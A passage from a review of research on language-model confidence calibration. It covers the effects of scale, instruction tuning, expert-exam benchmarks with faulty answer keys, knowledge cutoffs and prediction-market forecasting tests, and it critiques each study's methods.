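| HellaSWAG | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.119 | 0.112 | 0.021 |

"Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers" reports that pretrained models had up to 3.5 times lower expected calibration error (ECE) out of domain than the baselines, which matches the gap between RoBERTa and ESIM on MNLI. On Twitter data, the pretrained models were no better calibrated than ESIM. BERT also differs from ESIM in architecture and has about 28 times as many parameters, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Comparing BERT with RoBERTa is a fairer test of that effect, since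 they are the same size and RoBERTa was pretrained for longer on more text. RoBERTa had lower ECE on all three source datasets and on two of the three target datasets.

Temperature scaling fitted on the source data helped on MNLI but hardly at all on HellaSWAG. For BERT, the best temperature was 0.99 on the source data for the HellaSWAG task and 3.61 on HellaSWAG itself. Label smoothing worked much better on HellaSWAG. It trains the model to give the correct option a probability of 90% instead of 100% and to share the rest among the other options, which discourages extreme confidence. However, it worsened calibration on the source data, where RoBERTa's ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.088. Label smoothing is therefore better suited to cases where the target data is expected to be much harder than the source data.

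Si, Min and colleagues (2022) argued in *Re-Examining Calibration* that ECE made temperature scaling look more successful than it was. They trained a question-answering system on Natural Questions, a dataset based on Wikipedia passages, and tested it on other datasets. On HotpotQA, temperature scaling cut the system's ECE from 0.444 to 0.137. But nearly all the new confidences were between 0.1 and 0.5, for right and wrong answers alike. Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the system's accuracy on Natural Questions, produced an even lower ECE of 0.113.

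Si and colleagues' alternative measure, MacroCE, averages two errors: how far confidence falls below 1 on right answers, and how far it rises above 0 on wrong ones. Temperature scaling barely changed it, from 0.462 to 0.456. However, MacroCE depends more on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than on calibration. A model that gives every answer the same confidence scores 0.5, even if it is perfectly calibrated, and Si and colleagues' method, which gives only confidences of 0 or 1, had the best MacroCE on HotpotQA despite an ECE of 0.413. Temperature scaling did correct the average level of confidence, which had some practical value. In a small study on Natural Questions, with five people per condition, people were better at judging whether the system's answers were right when they saw temperature-scaled confidence than when they saw raw confidence (F1 scores of 0.54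 and 0.48, where 1 is perfect).

The best early evidence that scale improves calibration came from Kadavath and colleagues, who compared four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and the same architecture and training setup. On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, calibration almost always improved with size. The largest model was well calibrated even on logic questions that were difficult for it, without a correction fitted to those questions.

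This result held only when the prompt listed the options, each labeled with a letter. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that models tuned with human feedback would be less well calibrated, since such tuning concentrates probability on the outputs with the highest reward.

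### Size within one family

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tried to separate the effects of scale, tuning and architecture using the stated confidence of nine models. The clearest size comparison is between the Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which answered three sets of factual questions without answer options.

| Dataset | 8B accuracy | 8B ECE | 70B accuracy | 70B ECE |
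|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (easiest) | 67% | 0.221 | 83% | 0.070 |
| FaVIQ | 31% | 0.587 | 45% | 0.463 |
| SimpleQA (hardest) | 5% | 0.810 | 13% | 0.760 |

The larger model's ECE was about two thirds lower on TriviaQA but only 6% lower on SimpleQA. Chhikara concludes that scale mainly improves a model's ability to judge its own certainty, but the larger model seems to have had a lower ECE mainly because it got more answers right. If a model is overconfident in every confidence band, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum is between 0.86 and 0.91 for both models on all three datasets, so confidence hardly changed with the model's size or the difficulty of the questions.

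*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) reports the same mechanism, based on tests of 11 chat models from three families. The tests used ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (14 billion), accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 34% to 92% and ECE fell from 0.497 to 0.023. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose from 22% to 79% and ECE fell from 0.631 to 0.129.

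The larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose to match the confidence that models of every size expressed, not because they hedged more. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. Size also did little to improve how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The highest AUROC was 0.655, and Gemma 3 12B, which got 89% of the ARC-Challenge questions right, scored 0.509, barely above chance.

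Under distribution shift, if stated confidence stays at about the same level, a larger model will be better calibrated only if it gets more of the new dataset right.

Chhikara's other comparisons are harder to interpret. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without human-feedback tuning had a lower ECE on SimpleQA than Llama models with it, but the Llama models were a quarter of its size. Llama 4 Scout, which activates only part of its network for each token, had a lower ECE than GPT-4o-mini on SimpleQA and a higher one on the other two datasets. Newer training did help at a fixed size, as Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.153 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.221 for Llama 3 8B. Llama 3.1 8B was also 8 points more accurate, which again accounts for the improvement.

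The format of the questions mattered more than any of this. When Chhikara listed the correct answer to each SimpleQA question alongside three wrong options, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037 and its accuracy rose from 35% to 73%. Good calibration on multiple-choice questions, such as Kadavath and colleagues reported, is therefore weak evidence of good calibration when the same model has to produce the answer itself.

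Calibration also improves more slowly with model size on some kinds of text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model's uncertainty while generating text matches its loss on human text, which is a different kind of calibration. Across four model families, this calibration error fell more slowly with size on heavier-tailed data, where rare items make up more of the text. The theory predicts that error shrinks with the 0.10 power of model size for stories and the 0.33 power for code, so a tenfold larger model would remove about a fifth of the error for stories and about half for code. The measured rates were fairly close to these predictions.

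### The effect of tuning after pretraining

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports Kadavath and colleagues' warning about tuned models. It compares base models, which have had only pretraining, with versions of the same models tuned to follow instructions. This tests the effect of tuning better than comparing unrelated models would. The tuned versions were significantly worse calibrated on all three of the paper's confidence measures, with or without chat formatting.

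The chat format added a further bias. Six open models rated how likely an answer was to be correct, with the same answer presented either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence was up to 26% higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced overconfidence without retraining, but only narrowed the gap with the base models.

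Calibration may also depend on the kind of tuning. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues in which training on example answers tended to produce calibrated confidence, while training for reward produced overconfidence. A better-trained model is therefore not necessarily better calibrated, since more and better pretraining seems to help calibration but the tuning that makes a model more useful can harm it.

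### Comparisons of commercial models

The largest models are mostly commercial, and their developers rarely publish their sizes. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 of them 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times.

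| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |

The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. It and Claude Opus 4.6 both had a Brier score of 0.103, but Opus gained more from varying its confidence between questions. A model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy a has a Brier score of a(1 − a), which would be 0.143 for Gemini and 0.182 for Opus. Varying their confidence therefore improved Gemini's score by 0.040 and Opus's by 0.079. The difference in ECE between the two models is small compared with the variation between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro shows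 more clearly that similarly accurate models can differ in calibration, since it was about as accurate as Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had twice the ECE.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that the larger model in each generation had the better Brier score. ECE doesn't always follow, as the two Claude 4.5 models show, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. And these models differ in more than size. Their developers may have used different data, different tuning and different amounts of reasoning before each answer. Reasoning alone can change the result: GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort and 0.117 at the standard setting, with the same underlying model. The smaller GPT-5 Mini scored 0.131, between the two.

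In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) also found that a more accurate model can be worse calibrated. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate of their four models, at 80.9%, but had an ECE of 0.185 because its average confidence was 99.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less accurate, at 75.4%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.122. Some of the other figures look unreliable. Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on a test with four options, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in reading its answers. This weakens the study's main claim that the least competent models are the most overconfident, since Kimi K2 is its main example.

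*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six leading models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the guess was right or tended to be higher when the guess was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so differences in confidence mostly reflected which model was answering. The case study was small, but it used a task that models are unlikely to have practised.

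### Leaked questions and unknown training data

TriviaQA, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA are public, so their questions may be in the training data. This can make a model look better calibrated than it is. Suppose a model always gives 90% confidence but gets only 60% of new questions right, so its ECE is 0.30. If a fifth of the test questions have leaked and it gets all of those right, its accuracy on the test is 68% and its ECE falls to 0.22. If larger models have memorized more of the leaked questions, the test will also overstate how much size improves calibration.

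Private questions reduce this risk, but writing them is slow, and *Confidence Bench* has only 50 in each category. For a model that gets 70% right, sampling error on 50 questions is about 6 percentage points, large enough to hide modest differences in calibration between categories. Outsiders also can't check private questions for problems like the one Shen found in TruthfulQA. The correct answer came first in every question of the version used, so a model that always chose the first option would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before testing.

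It is also difficult to tell whether a model fails a question because the subject is unfamiliar or because the question is hard. Llama 3 might miss a SimpleQA question because the fact never appeared in its training data, or because it appeared once and the model didn't retain it. A direct test would be to train models of several sizes on the same known text, leaving out some subjects, and compare their calibration on the included and omitted subjects. None of these studies did that with language models.

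## Tests on expert questions in medicine, law and science

A specialist subject may be rare in a model's training data, so expert questions can help test calibration on unfamiliar material. But these questions also tend to be harder, and their answer keys are harder to get right. A single calibration figure therefore can't show whether overconfidence on an expert exam comes from unfamiliar subjects, difficult questions or wrong answer keys.

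### Difficulty without unfamiliarity

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions after publicly registering their planned analyses. The models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. On easy science questions and school reading tests, all but the smallest model were underconfident. The overall 9-point gap therefore depends on how many hard questions the researchers included.

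These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, that varies difficulty within one subject. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The true probability for each guess comes from US life tables. Confidence averaged 34.2% with a margin of 1 year, when the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% with a margin of 20 years, when it was 92.0%.

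Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. It arises when confidence responds less than accuracy to difficulty. Between the two margins, accuracy rose by 82 points and confidence by only 46. A straight line through the two results is

confidence = 29% + 0.56 × accuracy

which equals accuracy at about 66%. A model that follows this line is overconfident on any test where it gets fewer than 66% right and underconfident on any easier test, even if it knows both subjects equally well.

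Michael and colleagues also measured how fast each model's overconfidence grew with difficulty. This slope is 0 if confidence follows accuracy exactly and about 1 if confidence doesn't change. It was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, which gave about the same confidence regardless of the margin. The average was 0.17 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.73 for the other six.

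Accuracy does not explain this difference, because ten of the 11 models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%, close to the 56.8% that perfect guesses would have earned, but ECE ranged from 0.025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.267 for Claude Haiku 3. The reasoning models adjusted their confidence better, whereas the larger models in Shen's tests were better calibrated because their accuracy rose. However, LifeEval states the margin in each question, so the model can see how hard the question is, and a question about a rare disease does not include that information.

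### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) is the best-known expert benchmark. It has 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. Models are prompted to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, o3-mini, extracts the answer and confidence and marks the answer against the key. It records a confidence of 100% if the reply contains none.

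The benchmark reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. RMS error gives large gaps more weight than ECE does, so it is never smaller than an ECE computed on the same bands.

| Model | Date of figures | Accuracy | RMS calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Release, 2025 | 2.7% | 89 |
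| o1 | Release, 2025 | 8.0% | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | Release, 2025 | 8.5% | 73 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | Release, 2025 | 13.4% | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36.2% | 47 |
| Muse Spark | May 2026 | 40.6% | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3% | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May 2026 | 46.4% | 51 |

The 2026 figures are from the leaderboard of Scale AI, one of the benchmark's two organisers, as reproduced in Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*. GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were almost equally accurate, but their calibration errors differed by 13 points. Higher accuracy has not always brought better calibration. In August 2025, the most accurate model on the leaderboard in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) got 25.3% right with a calibration error of 50. By May 2026, the most accurate model scored 21 points higher, with a calibration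 error of 51.

These errors come partly from how Phan and colleagues chose the questions. Contributors could submit a question only if leading models failed it. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence and gets 800 right. It is perfectly calibrated on those questions. On an exam made up of the 200 it missed, its confidence is still 80% but its accuracy is zero, so its calibration error is 80 points.

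GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 served as filters in this way, so the exam was bound to make them look overconfident. Grok 2 was not a filter and still had a calibration error of 87, but models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 produced a question that passed the filter. If the models answered most of the rejected questions correctly and were as confident on them as on the accepted ones, the filter would account for much of their calibration error.

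### Wrong answer keys

A filter that keeps only the questions models get wrong also keeps questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 with wrong keys, and a model gives the right answer to 90% of the questions. It gets 95 of the 950 questions with correct keys wrong. It is also marked wrong on nearly all of the other 50, because a correct answer doesn't match a wrong key. The filter keeps about 145 questions, and about a third of them have wrong keys, compared with 5% of the submissions.

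Phan and colleagues audited samples of the exam and estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. According to an earlier version of the Wikipedia article on the exam, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partially replicated the finding.

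For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions with help from models. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. One question described a patient with complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The original answer located the damage in the reticular formation, but the corrected answer is the midbrain. A model that answered "midbrain" at 95% confidence would have been scored as confidently wrong under the original key.

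The table gives results before and after the revision for four of the models tested. The "revised questions" are those where the question or answer changed, not only the worked solution.

| Model | Accuracy, full exam | Calibration error, full exam | Accuracy, revised questions | Calibration error, revised questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 45 → 36 | 14.4% → 52.5% | 63 → 28 |
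| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 40 → 32 | 20.0% → 50.2% | 59 → 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 56 → 49 | 19.0% → 48.9% | 74 → 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 56 → 46 | 7.9% → 47.5% | 70 → 28 |

The revision reduced each model's calibration error on the full exam by between an eighth and a fifth. Faulty questions therefore caused some of the apparent overconfidence, but most of it remained. The 689 uncertain questions may contain further errors.

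Zhai and colleagues rewrote unclear questions as well as correcting the answer keys, so the fall in calibration error does not come only from better keys. The new wording also affected the models' responses, as their average confidence on questions with faulty wording rose by 2 to 11 points after the repair. Models proposed some of the repairs, which could bias the new keys towards answers that models give, although experts made the final decisions. One could isolate the effect of the keys by re-marking the models' original answers with the corrected keys, using only questions whose wording didn't change.

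### Medical specialties

If unfamiliar subjects caused most of the overconfidence on expert questions, calibration should be worse in rarer medical fields. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) compared 11 fields using ten open models and 1,810 multiple-choice questions. Six were common specialties such as cardiology and paediatrics, with 145 questions each, and the other five were fields that benchmarks seldom cover, such as occupational therapy and clinical laboratory science. They measured uncertainty mainly with a form of agreement confidence, based on how widely ten sampled answers were spread over the options.

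The rarer fields were mostly not harder. Llama 3.1 70B answered 75% to 85% of questions correctly in the common specialties and 87% to 93% in four of the five rarer ones. But the questions on rarer fields came from a different dataset, drawn from practice tests freely available online. They may have been easier, or the models may have seen them in training, so a field that benchmarks neglect is not necessarily unfamiliar to a model.

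In the fifth rare field, speech and language pathology, by contrast, all ten models scored between 27% and 35%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Unfamiliarity could explain this, but it would be odd for a model to do so badly in this field and so well in occupational therapy. A faulty answer key would also bring every model close to chance. Asking speech therapists to answer a sample of the questions independently would help decide between the two explanations.

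Calibration varied between fields, and more accurate models were not always better calibrated. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B (89% against 85%) but had worse calibration. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the least accurate models, was the best at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, but its calibration was among the worst. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, which has extra training on biomedical text, was the most accurate model on questions about procedures and operations (71.5%) but did worst on both of these measures.

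Testoni and Calixto also built conformal sets with a 90% coverage target for three of the models, using the six common specialties.

| Model | Overall coverage | Range over the six specialties | Average number of options in a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 91.0–96.5% | 1.18 |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 86.2–92.4% | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.5% | 83.3–89.7% | 1.08 |

OpenBioLLM's lowest coverage was 86.2%, in infectious diseases. With 145 questions, sampling error is about 2.5 points, so a true coverage of 90% could easily produce this result. Llama 3.1 fell short in every specialty, so the problem probably lies in its prediction sets generally rather than in particular unfamiliar subjects. To separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, a study would have to compare common and rare fields on questions that the model gets right equally often. If confidence were still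 higher in the rare fields, difficulty could not explain the difference.

### Warnings and missing answers

Doctors often have to decide with incomplete information. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this with five models and 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In their first experiment, they left the clinical details unchanged and added increasingly strong warnings, from a note that some details "may be incomplete" to a statement that the information might not support a fully certain diagnosis.

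Warnings that information was missing barely changed the models' confidence. GPT-4o's average fell from 90.9% without a warning to 89.5% with the strongest one, and GPT-5's from 80.9% to 79.8%. No information was missing, and accuracy barely changed either (GPT-4o's rose from 78.4% to 80.4%), so a calibrated model should have ignored the warnings. Tahermazandarani and colleagues instead interpret the small change in confidence as a failure to take uncertainty into account. The results on unaltered questions are more informative about calibration. On these, GPT-5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.040, while Mistral 7B gave an average confidence of 98.7% and got 49.8% right.

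In the second experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted only that option as right.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average confidence | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
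| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 chose the new option only half as often as GPT-4o, but its average confidence was 12 points lower than on the original questions, and it made fewer than half as many high-confidence mistakes. Its confidence therefore partly reflected the problem even when it didn't choose the new option.

However, the replacement option, "insufficient information", was not quite true, because the question still contained all the information needed to work out the correct answer, even though that answer was no longer listed. A model that had worked it out could reasonably reject the replacement and pick the closest remaining option. "None of the above" would have been accurate, although Kadavath and colleagues found that models also choose that option too rarely.

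This experiment measures how models handle a faulty list of options, not an unfamiliar subject. To test the effect of missing information directly, researchers could delete a decisive finding, such as a blood test result, from the patient's description. After doctors confirmed that the answer no longer followed, the researchers could compare the model's confidence on the full and shortened versions.

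### Confidence as a trigger for looking things up

Some systems use retrieval, which means they search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. Searching takes time and can turn up misleading text, so developers may run a search only when the model's confidence is low. This works only if the model's confidence is lower on questions where it needs help than on other questions.

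*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B on three sets of 500 biomedical questions. The paper's main measure of confidence was the difference between the probabilities of the model's top two options.

| | MedQA (US licensing exam) | MMLU-Pro (health and biology) | MedXpertQA (specialist questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without retrieval | 72.2% | 80.8% | 14.8% |
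| Accuracy with retrieval | 74.6% | 79.4% | 26.0% |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.781 | 0.891 | 0.506 |

Confidence ranked answers well on the two easier sets, where retrieval made little difference. On the specialist questions, where retrieval helped most, the ranking was close to chance, and the best confidence threshold triggered a search for every question. The researchers tried several corrections, including density-ratio weighting, but none raised the AUROC above 0.507. They recommend always retrieving when nobody has checked the confidence on the questions at hand.

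Guessing explains some of the poor ranking. MedXpertQA has ten options per question, so a model that knew 5% of the answers and guessed the rest would get about 15% right, which was Qwen2.5-32B's score. Nearly two thirds of its right answers would then be lucky guesses, which no confidence measure could distinguish from unlucky ones. Even if the model ranked every answer it knew above every wrong answer, its AUROC would be only about 0.68. The fall in AUROC from 0.781 on MedQA therefore partly reflects the difficulty of the questions and the number of options.

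Guessing cannot explain the results for stronger models. She and her colleagues tested five of them on 200 questions from each set, using the models' stated confidence. Qwen3.7-Plus got 57.5% of the specialist questions right, far more than guessing would produce, but its AUROC fell from 0.869 on MedQA to 0.614 on the specialist questions. By the same reasoning as above, its highest possible AUROC on those questions was about 0.96. GLM-5.1 fell from 0.842 to 0.538 and MiniMax-M2.5 from 0.815 to 0.532.

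The other two models fit the pattern less clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's AUROC fell from 0.542 on MedQA to 0.408 on the specialist questions, while Kimi-K2.6's rose from 0.461 to 0.493. DeepSeek made only about eight mistakes on MedQA, too few for a reliable AUROC, so it is hard to say whether its ranking was worse on the specialist questions.

The study describes confidence on the easier sets as "well calibrated", but it measured ranking and reported no calibration error. It also gives inconsistent AUROC values for the main confidence measure on MedXpertQA: 0.391 in a test on 200 questions, 0.45 in a comparison of measures and 0.506 in the main results. All three are too low to be useful for deciding when to search, so the practical conclusion holds for this model. But the specialist questions differ from the licensing exam in difficulty and number of options as well as subject. Giving every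 question the same number of options and comparing questions of similar difficulty would show whether the specialist subject matter has an effect of its own.

### Science and law

Results on science questions suggest that difficulty matters more than the broad subject. Most models tested by Michael and colleagues were underconfident on SciQ, a set of science questions on which they did well. Models have been heavily overconfident on *Humanity's Last Exam*, which consists largely of mathematics and science. The two tests used different models, and the exam's question filter and faulty answer keys exaggerate the contrast. Still, the SciQ results show that models are not generally overconfident on easier science questions.

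Comparing calibration between sciences is also difficult because the quality of the answer keys differs. Among the questions that failed the first check by Zhai and colleagues, 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers were wrong. In physics and engineering, reviewers could not determine whether about two thirds to three quarters of the answers were correct. After revision, the models' accuracy rose most in physics and in biology and medicine. Without the corrections, those subjects would have looked harder than they were, and the models more overconfident.

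These benchmarks provide little evidence about law. The law school admission questions that Michael and colleagues used test logic and require no legal knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* includes law among its subjects, but Phan and colleagues report calibration only for the exam as a whole. They also told reviewers to make sure that legal questions specify a date, because the law changes. Without a date, a new statute or ruling can make the answer key wrong, and an up-to-date model would then look overconfident.

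Law could provide a good test of how unfamiliarity affects calibration. Researchers could ask a model how long a person has to sue over a broken written contract in each US state, under the law in force on a given date. The questions would take nearly the same form and require nearly the same reasoning, and the statutes would provide the correct answers. The main difference between states would be the amount of text about their law in the model's training data, which researchers could estimate from a public collection of web pages. If the model's confidence stayed the same while its accuracy fell in the states with less text, unfamiliarity would be the most likely cause.

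## Tests on future events and unsolved problems

The cleanest tests of novelty use questions about events after the model's training data ended, such as elections, or mathematical problems that were still unsolved then. A model may have seen the answer to almost any exam question, but it can't have memorised an answer that didn't exist when it was trained. Public records and computer-checked proofs also establish the correct answers more reliably than many exam keys do.

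Only the answer to a forecasting question has to be new, though. In a question about an election, the candidates, the country and the polls may all be familiar. Many events are also hard for anyone to predict, so forecasts should be compared with a baseline, usually the base rate, which is the share of questions that turn out "yes". If 40% do, giving every question a 40% chance has a Brier score of 0.24, and a model with a higher score did worse than this constant forecast.

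### Finding the cutoff

Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that this date indicates when answers become unreliable but doesn't guarantee that the model knows nothing about later events. The cutoff may apply only to the pretraining data, and fine-tuning data collected afterwards may contain newer facts.

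Paleka and colleagues give the example of a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it reported no meeting. When the instructions gave its cutoff as November 2023, it produced the correct date, 15 November. This doesn't prove that its training data included later events, because the press had already discussed a possible visit that October and the model could have guessed the day. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

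A model's knowledge can also end before its stated training cutoff. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for abrupt drops in answer quality.

| Model | Cutoff according to developer | Cutoff according to model | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
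| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.25 out of 2 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Part of each drop comes from the model declining to answer more often, which also scores zero. Still, a single cutoff date describes this pattern badly, and a test that treats every event before the stated cutoff as known will include many that the model has little information about.

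The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone tests a model in 2025 on forecasting questions that have already been settled, including whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have been settled by 2025 if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found that, for reasons like this, at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10% in another could be answered without forecasting.

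### Lost knowledge and lost calibration

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models do worse on questions settled after their cutoff. It tested nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Of these, 201 were settled before every model's stated cutoff and 276 after all of them. The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Human forecasters' predictions from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 and 0.243, so the later questions were only slightly harder.

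The scores also got worse at a different time for each model. GPT-5.1's rose by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 at its cutoff in January 2025. Questions from the last three months of 2024 came after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek's. GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 on them and DeepSeek scored 0.136, although the two models did about equally well on questions that were new to both. A general change in how hard world events were to predict can't explain that difference.

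Li and colleagues also told the models to use only what was known before January 2023, but this closed just 48% of the gap between earlier and later questions. Old questions therefore can't replace new ones, even when the model's written reasoning never mentions a later event.

A jump in the Brier score shows that a model has lost knowledge, but not that it has lost calibration. Consider a model that gives 90% confidence before its cutoff and is right 90% of the time, for a Brier score of 0.09. After the cutoff it might do either of two things:

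| After the cutoff | Confidence | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lowers its confidence | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| The model keeps its confidence | 90% | 71% | 0.24 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident by 19 points, but they have the same Brier score. Li and colleagues report Brier scores but not calibration errors, so their results could come from either kind of model.

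### Prediction markets

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) measured calibration on such questions directly. Its test, KalshiBench, used 300 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. All were settled in October and November 2025, after the five models' stated cutoffs. The outcome was "yes" for 40% of them. In the table, a 10% chance of "yes" counts as 90% confidence in "no".

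| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap (points) | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 32.4% |

All five were overconfident, especially in their most confident forecasts. But Nel's headline figures are much worse than these, and Nel concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration. GPT-5.2's ECE, for example, was 0.395, but that figure probably comes from a misread scale. Nel prompted the model for an answer and then for its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number of 50 or more for all but one of the 300 questions. If those numbers were all chances of "yes" and its answers matched them, it would have answered "yes" to almost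 every question and been right only about 40% of the time. Its accuracy was 65%, so it must often have answered "no" and then given its confidence in "no".

Nel's calculation compares GPT-5.2's average of 80% with the 40% of outcomes that were "yes". Comparing it with accuracy instead gives the 15-point gap in the table. Nel's Brier score of 0.433 has the same fault. Treating the numbers as confidence in the chosen answer gives roughly 0.25, about level with the base-rate forecast's 0.24. Some of the other models' figures look affected too. Claude Opus 4.5 used the scale as intended, giving 177 numbers below 50, so its ECE of 0.120 and Brier score of 0.227 are more reliable. That Brier score is better than the base-rate forecast's by only 0.013.

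KalshiBench has no earlier questions for comparison, so it can't show whether these models were better calibrated on events covered in their training data. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, included both earlier and later questions. They sampled 3,000 settled questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, and gave six models the question alone, with no search.

| Model | Stated or estimated cutoff | Brier score, settled by end of 2024 | Brier score, settled from 30 June 2025 |
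|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
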